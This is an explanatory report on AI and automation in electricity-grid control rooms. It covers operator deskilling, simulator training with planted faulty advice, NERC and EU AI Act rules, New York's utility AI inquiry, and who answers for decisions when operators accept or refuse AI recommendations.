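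Aviation offers a useful comparison for skill loss. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This is a concern for grid operators because their work consists almost entirely of such thinking.

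A study of doctors suggests that skill can decline quickly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies at Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, so occasional manual work had not fully protected their skill.

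Evidence from within the grid industry is mostly expectations. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) draws on interviews with experts from several kinds of power-system control room and a questionnaire for transmission operators in the Nordic countries. A more volatile grid has made operators' work more active, but the experts expect automation to make it more passive again. They also expect operators to need regular training to keep their manual skills. Several of these predictions agree with Bainbridge, but Svensson did not test how well operators could work by hand.

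### Five changes to operator training

An instructor can make the AI assistant give wrong advice and record whether the operator notices. The 2008 process-control experiment supports this exercise, so it has better evidence than most training ideas, though none from a grid. It belongs in the simulator because wrong advice in a real control room could cause an accident.

Instructors should also record how often trainees reject good advice, because a trainee who rejects everything will catch every planted error but gain nothing from the assistant. One person's score is weak evidence. By the formula for emergency controllers, an operator who catches ten planted errors in a row could still plausibly miss 26% of such errors. A company can learn more by combining the results of all its operators and looking for the kinds of error that many of them miss.

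In manual shifts, operators switch off the automation for a while when the grid is calm and do the work themselves. Bainbridge recommended this and the Nordic experts want regular manual training, but the evidence for it is mainly expert opinion. The colonoscopy results suggest that a little manual work may not be enough.

The cost of manual practice can be modest. If an autopilot saves €20 million a year, the sum Swissgrid estimates for 2025, turning it off for one hour a day would give up about 4% of the saving, or roughly €830,000. Those hours, shared among 30 operators, would give each about 12 hours of practice a year. But calm hours give practice only in easy decisions, so manual shifts can't replace the simulator.

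In a takeover drill, the automation fails during an exercise and the operator has to continue without it. The support for these drills is expert opinion and the experience of 2003. A failure in the first minute tests an alert operator who has just studied the grid. A more realistic drill lets the software run for an hour first, which gives the operator time to lose track of the grid's state. Companies also have to hold the drills, and ERCOT had cancelled its load-shedding drills in the winter when it needed them most.

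In training, operators learn which data the software uses, which situations its developers never tested and what its typical mistakes look like. A useful lesson about ACAT would have been that it could handle only the loss of lines and transformers, on a grid with a fixed layout. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles for a project on AI in aviation and found that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase trust and acceptance.

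That should reassure managers who fear that being frank about the aid's limits will put operators off. But people who trust an aid don't necessarily judge its advice well, and the review doesn't show that those who know its limits catch more errors. In the process-control experiment, seeing the aid fail worked better than being told that it might. Teaching the limits probably works best when combined with planted advice.

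In **silent running**, the tool calculates its answers alongside the operators for some months but doesn't act on them. There is good practical evidence that this finds faults in the tool, as it did before the Nordic changeover of 2025. Its value as training is less certain. It would probably teach operators more if they made their own decision first, then saw the algorithm's answer and discussed the differences. Bose and colleagues estimate that operators need months to become comfortable with new procedures, so a trial of a few weeks may be too short to train them.

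American companies can do all this under the present standard. A company that introduces an assistant could keep the manual task on its list and add two new ones, for supervising the assistant and for working without it. The first new task could require an operator to reject a recommendation that would leave a line overloaded after a single failure, and to bring loading within limits in 15 minutes. The company would then have to teach the task and, within six months, verify that every operator can perform it. Repeating the check every year would go beyond the standard, but it would reveal a decline in skill that a single check can't.

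### One exercise, from preparation to debrief

The following invented exercise combines wrong advice with a takeover. Three identical lines carry up to 400 megawatts each into a city. If one fails, the other two share the load equally, so the city's imports must not exceed 800 megawatts. A gas plant and a hydro station inside the city's network can raise their output to reduce imports.

The instructor loads a saved state of the grid and uses contingency analysis to confirm that the problem exists and has a solution. The instructor then changes one entry in the assistant's data to show that the gas plant can add 100 megawatts, when a fault limits it to 40. The handover log mentions the fault, so the trainee has a fair chance of noticing the error. The trainee knows that the assistant will be wrong in some of the day's exercises, but not which ones. A colleague plays the staff of both power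 stations on a separate telephone line, so that nobody gives an order to a real station by mistake.

The trainee first spends an hour on routine work with the assistant. The table starts after that.

| Minute | What happens | What a good response looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Imports reach 900 megawatts. If one line failed, the other two would carry 450 each, or 112.5% of their limit | See the violation and note that the time limit is 15 minutes |
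| 2 | The assistant recommends 100 megawatts more from the gas plant | Compare this with the handover log, or telephone the plant |
| 4 | If asked, the gas plant reports that it can add only 40 | Order 40 from the gas plant and 60 from the hydro station |
| 9 | Imports are back at 800. The instructor freezes the assistant and the contingency analysis, with no alarm | Notice that the time shown on both displays has stopped |
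| 12 | Imports rise to 830, which only the live measurements show | Calculate by hand that each remaining line would carry 415, and order 30 more from the hydro station |
| 20 | Imports are at 800 again and the exercise ends | Have reported the failed software to the supervisor and the reliability coordinator |

If the trainee accepts the wrong advice, the gas plant stops at 40 megawatts and imports fall only to 860 megawatts. Contingency analysis then shows 107.5%, and the trainee still has several minutes to find out why. The instructor delays the freeze until the trainee solves this problem, because otherwise the first mistake would hide the second.

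In the debrief, the instructor rewinds to minute 2 and asks the trainee to explain the decision before revealing what was wrong with the advice, because people find it hard to remember what they were thinking once they know the answer. The simulator's records show which displays the trainee opened and when. Bose and colleagues suggest analysing such records with machine learning to learn which cues operators notice and how they reason. Identifying those cues seems feasible with eye tracking, but an open display doesn't prove that anyone read it, so the conversation is still necessary.

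The replay then moves to minute 9, when the displays froze. If the trainee noticed at minute 14, the instructor can compare that five-minute delay with the 90 minutes in Ohio and discuss what revealed the freeze. The training record includes whether the trainee caught the wrong advice, how long the first overload lasted, how long the freeze went unnoticed, and whether the hand calculation was right.

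The trainee's next exercise should contain correct advice, to test whether the trainee now refuses to use the assistant in general. If most trainees overlook the stopped clock, the software may also need to change, since a warning that fills half the screen would help more than further training on vigilance.

### Finding the people and the time

Training takes operators off shift, and somebody has to cover for them. Staffing one desk day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or a little over five people who each work 1,700 hours. Five extra days in the simulator for each of 30 operators would take 1,200 hours, about 70% of one person's year. Most transmission companies can afford that, but it is hard to arrange in a control room that already relies on overtime.

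Retirements limit how long a company can wait. If a team of 30 replaces two veterans a year, then eight years after automation arrives, more than half its members will have joined since. Before the Nordic countries automated the activation of reserves in 2025, for example, operators mostly arranged it by telephone, as Svensson notes, and a new operator may never have made such a call. Companies can ask veterans to help write exercises and train instructors before they leave, and can save difficult events from the control room for replay in the simulator.

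New technical jobs are also appearing. Svensson expects some of the skill to shift towards fixing bugs and understanding algorithms, and companies to need new IT departments. Great Britain has already added a round-the-clock battery desk, and Swissgrid makes individual engineers responsible for parts of its autopilot.

The American training rules mostly leave out the staff who maintain control-room software. PER-005-2 covers support staff who coordinate or assess outages for the current or next day, or who set operating limits. NERC excluded software staff because, by May 2013, it had found only two events that involved both a loss of control-room software and a lack of training. FERC accepted this but told NERC to reconsider if later events suggested that these staff needed training. The exclusion looks odd after a blackout in which failed software played a large part, and it is harder to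 defend for AI. An engineer who retrains a model overnight can change the advice that operators get in the morning, yet the standard doesn't require that engineer to learn how operators use it.

Companies may also fill the time that automation saves with other work. At Swissgrid, the autopilot freed operators for other tasks just as they had to relieve overloaded lines more often. That is a sensible use of their time as long as the autopilot works, but if it fails on a busy day, operators must do the old task as well as the new ones.

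CAISO's software for outage requests replaced the daily work of about five analysts. If CAISO moved all of them to other jobs and the software then failed, nobody would be free to review the next day's requests. CAISO could postpone many of them, but not urgent grid repairs. A company can prepare for such a failure by deciding, before it automates a task, how many people must remain able to do it by hand, and by reserving time in the shift schedule for them to practice.

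## Who answers for the decision: operator authority, the EU AI Act and New York's audit

An operator who accepts a machine's advice usually has to answer for the result, so operators judge a tool partly by what would happen to them if it were wrong. Koster thought this was why TenneT's operators checked most information against a second source. The rules on responsibility differ between North America and Europe, and neither set covers all the software operators already use.

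### Operators' authority under North American standards

NERC's reliability standards bind grid companies, and regulators fine the company rather than the operator for violations. An employer can still dismiss an operator, and NERC can withdraw an operator's certificate for gross negligence.

The main standard for transmission operations, TOP-001, requires a transmission company to keep its area reliable by acting itself or instructing others. Recipients must carry out an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A now-retired standard also required companies to give their operators the responsibility and authority for such actions.

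Another standard, EOP-011, requires a company's emergency plan to include load shedding that operators control by hand and can carry out in time. After the 2003 blackout, joint American and Canadian investigators recommended protecting operators from lawsuits if they shed load under approved guidelines. They also recommended that regulators publicly affirm that such load shedding is not a sign of failure. Without that assurance, an operator might wait too long, because people blame the operator who cuts off a city and may never learn that doing so prevented a blackout.

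Nobody has made a similar recommendation for operators who follow an algorithm, and the NERC standards do not specify whether operators may ignore a tool's advice or must record it. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel and excludes discussion of possible options, so advice on a screen becomes an instruction only when an operator passes it on. If closed-loop software acts by itself, no person has given a command, though the company is still responsible for its area.

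TOP-001 lets operators approve or refuse planned outages and maintenance of the company's monitoring and analysis tools, so an operator could postpone a software update on a stormy evening. It is less clear whether this power applies when an engineer retrains a model overnight without taking it out of service.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and did not expect rules to keep pace with its adoption. They describe the risk as shared among utilities, vendors, regulators and developers. This is accurate but little comfort to the operator, who is the one in the control room when something goes wrong. Small utilities are also in a weak position because they often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have them changed,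 and some vendors may go out of business before they can help with an investigation.

### Which grid software the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software used in electricity supply as high-risk only if it is a safety component, its purpose concerns managing and operating the supply, and the company using it has been designated as critical by its government. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a large transmission company but not at a small distributor.

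The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) went out for consultation in May 2026. They state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

Fixed-rule automation falls outside the Act. The law defines AI by its ability to infer an output from its inputs, and its preamble leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people. A load-shedding relay therefore isn't AI under the Act, even though it has a safety function.

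Optimisation software probably falls outside the high-risk class. In 2025 the Commission published separate guidance that leaves some well-established optimisation methods out of the definition of AI. Even if a court ruled that these methods are AI, the draft guidelines exclude software from the high-risk class if it only improves efficiency or cost and doesn't directly protect people or equipment. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, likewise states that software intended solely for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function.

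However, the amended law still has a second test, under which a component counts as a safety component if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". An autopilot for balancing energy is meant to save money, but a bad enough failure could contribute to a blackout. The draft guidelines would probably exclude such an autopilot because they focus on whether software directly protects the infrastructure, though a court could read the second test more broadly.

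The European Commission's examples for electricity show how fine the distinctions are. The table combines the Commission's descriptions with the classification in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

| What the AI does | High-risk in the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| Guards the perimeter of a site with cameras or radar | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as stability or shutdown | Yes |
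| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts demand to help optimise the grid | No |
| Forecasts imbalances for each quarter-hour | No |

The second and third rows could describe the same software. The Commission's reason for the third is that the tool only enriches the operator's decision, but the tool in the second row also supports decisions. The rows are harder to reconcile because, under the general part of the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a purpose is high-risk. A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a person who approves its output.

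The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also has a gap. It correctly argues that a false warning creates no outage, but a missing warning can be dangerous, as it was in Ohio in 2003. The Commission also points out that the warning is only one of several safety measures, which is a better argument as long as the others work and operators still pay attention to them.

Few of the tools in use today would count as high-risk under the draft. GridOptions uses mathematical optimisation and only gives advice, so it is probably not high-risk. Swissgrid's Optimizer uses learned models, but Switzerland is outside the EU, and a similar system inside the EU would probably count as optimisation. A controller like HADREC, which learns to shed load in emergencies, would almost certainly be high-risk, but no grid company is known to use such software.

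### Duties to the people who supervise it, and when they begin

For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the original 2024 text, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness probably won't prevent the bias, because operators may still have no time to check the output.

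Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A grid company would have to:

- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- use the system as its instructions require, and make sure that any input data it controls are suitable
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to create a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the company controls them
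- tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system at work.

The first item could help an operator because it puts a duty on the company. An operator who had never trained on the tool, or whose managers discouraged overruling it, could point to the company's failure to meet that duty. The article does not mention time, so a company might argue that "support" covers only training and staff, but an operator with ten seconds to decide lacks support in any ordinary sense.

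When a controller acts within a second, nobody can reverse its decision before it takes effect. The company would have to meet Article 14 by limiting what the controller can do and by letting operators switch it off beforehand and reconnect customers afterwards.

Companies must take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who use AI, whatever the system's risk class. The 2026 amendment weakened this rule, so companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. NERC's training standard is stricter because it makes companies verify that operators can perform each task.

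The high-risk rules for electricity were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late, and the July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in certain regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

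According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards.

This gives companies a reason to install a controller before the duty to keep its logs applies. If a developer retrains a learned controller twice a week, as the team in Jiangsu did, each version may behave differently even though its design is the same. Operators would notice the change in behaviour, but it might not end the exemption.

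### What New York asked its utilities

New York's Public Service Commission began with an inquiry into which AI systems utilities use, which it opened by an order issued on 17 September 2026. The headline of Walton's (2026) report on the order, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, uses the word "audits", but the commission had not examined the systems or found faults in them, and it acknowledged that the extent of their use was still unclear. The "growing dependency" is a concern that prompted the inquiry, and nobody has yet measured it.

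According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection that includes Walton's article, electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The commission will compare those policies with common frameworks for governing AI. The commission's concerns include invented answers, wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system may fail when conditions change. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must file further reports twice a year and state which kind of model they use.

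The commission defines AI much more broadly than the EU does, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. Read literally, this includes dispatch optimisers and perhaps even automatic generation control. A long list would be tedious to compile, but it would include software that operators rely on and the EU's high-risk rules leave out.

The utilities' first replies were cooperative but gave little detail. National Grid said it was reviewing the order, promised to provide the inventory, and pointed to its existing policies on customer data. Con Edison, which serves New York City, said it used AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. Neither mentioned using AI to advise operators on shift. They may not use it for that, or their spokespeople may have chosen more familiar examples. The inventories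 could also miss the state's most important control room, because the order covers utilities and the company that runs New York's bulk grid answers mainly to federal regulators.

Other states may follow. Roman (2026) reported in October that Connecticut's attorney general had petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review (*Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*).

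A regulator can learn from an inventory that a tool exists, but investigators also need to know what the tool did at a particular moment. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thought most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. The "most" deserves caution because it is one person's judgement, not a survey result. Existing rules would not prevent the problem. TOP-001 requires companies to keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days. These records show what the operator ordered but need not include what the tool displayed.

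### An invented overload after bad advice

In this invented example, line A is carrying 392 megawatts at 17:30, close to its limit of 400, and demand is rising. A tool recommends opening a coupler in a substation, which would move 90 megawatts from A to two other lines, B and C. Line B is carrying 240 megawatts and can carry 300. The tool predicts that B and C will share the extra power equally, so B would rise to 285 megawatts, or 95% of its limit.

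The operator accepts after 40 seconds. But a crew had taken C out of service half an hour earlier, and the tool's data still show it as available. All 90 megawatts go to B, which reaches 330 megawatts, or 110% of its limit. The operator closes the coupler six minutes later, and no customer loses power.

An ordinary log would show that the operator opened the coupler and that line B then overloaded. On that evidence, the operator made a mistake. A fair judgement needs more:

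| To judge | Records needed |
| --- | --- |
| The operator | What the screen showed, including any sign that C was out; when the advice appeared and when the operator accepted it; other alarms and calls in those 40 seconds; the operator's training on the tool |
| The tool | The exact input data, with times; the software version and settings; the options it compared and the loads it predicted |
| The company | Who had to update C's status, and when they did; earlier complaints about late data; test results and known limits; the number of recommendations per shift; the rule on which ones operators must check |

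With these records, investigators can rerun the tool on the old data, and it should again predict 95% for line B. If it doesn't, the records are incomplete or the software has changed. The investigators then correct the status of C and run the tool once more. If it now predicts 110% and no longer recommends opening the coupler, the fault lay in the data. If it still recommends opening the coupler, the tool itself is faulty. A language model may answer differently each time, so the company would also have to save the model's original answer.

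To judge the operator, the company could replay the situation in a simulator for ten colleagues who don't know how it ended. If eight also accept the advice, the overload resulted mainly from how the company set up the work. If nine notice that C is carrying no power and refuse, the operator probably missed something that colleagues could reasonably expect them to see. Ten people is a small sample, but the result is better evidence than the opinion of a manager who already knows that line B overloaded.

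### The same evening, with good advice refused

Now suppose C is in service and the data are correct. The tool gives the same advice, but the operator rejects it. Twenty minutes later, line A reaches 412 megawatts, 103% of its limit, and the operator has to pay power stations to change their output.

The records from the first case are needed again, along with some new ones:

- **For the operator:** the reason for refusing, recorded before the overload, and any other remedy the operator considered or tested.
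- **For the tool:** a simulation of what would have happened if the operator had accepted, including after the loss of any single line, and a list of the tool's recent errors.
- **For the company:** whether it had told operators about repairs to the tool, and how it had treated earlier refusals.

An operator can be right to refuse advice that turns out to be good. If the tool had missed an outage the week before, and the company had repaired the data link without telling the shift, the operator would still have reason to distrust the tool. The refusal is harder to defend if the operator knew about the repair and had time to test the advice, but never used the tool.

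Mistaken refusals are also harder to detect. If an operator accepts bad advice on this evening, the resulting overload sets off an alarm, whereas refusing good advice often only raises costs, and nobody can be certain what would have happened if the operator had accepted it. A company that investigates only alarms will therefore mostly find operators who trusted the tool too much. Its operators may learn that refusing is safer for them, even when it is worse for the grid.

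Some companies might accidentally create the opposite pressure. If accepting the AI's recommendation takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation, a busy operator will tend to accept. A company could avoid this by asking for a short reason after a random sample of both acceptances and refusals. NESO's proposal to record the reasons for important decisions would supply some of this information, as long as operators don't expect managers to use it mainly against them.

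### Whether a required approval protects anyone

Supporters of human approval can point to the first invented case, where a person may know about the crew on line C when the software lacks that information. In Texas, operators in a neighbouring region held off cutting power flows because they understood how serious the emergency was. Approval can also stop an error that a faulty autopilot might repeat every quarter-hour. It also gives someone on shift a recognised right to say no to a tool that managers are keen to use.

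Critics reply that the person is often responsible without having any real control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Neither wrote mainly about electricity, but the expensive battery instructions that British operators approved in 2023 fit their description, and NERC acknowledged in its 2024 white paper that operators may check less over time.

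Both sides can be right about different decisions. TenneT's operators have time in the evening to compare strategies for the next day, so their approval reflects a considered choice. NESO's operators take too many balancing actions to examine each one, so requiring individual approval would mostly record who approved an action without ensuring that they had assessed it.

An operator's approval of AI advice is meaningful only if the operator has time to check the advice, can see the relevant data, has a workable alternative and can refuse without punishment. Companies can test this by planting wrong advice in simulator exercises. If operators catch nine errors out of ten, their approval protects the public, but if they catch only one, the company shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard or cite it afterwards as proof that the operator was in charge.

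When decisions are too fast to check, they have to be approved in advance. Engineers and managers could sign off the controller, its limits and the conditions in which it may act, much as they approve relay settings. Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need a fallback and conditions for manual control. The operator would then answer for switching the controller on or off under those conditions, and the people who signed would answer for what it did while it was on. Companies may resist this because named managers would take on responsibility that used to fall on the operator. Some operators may also resist giving up a decision that has long been theirs.
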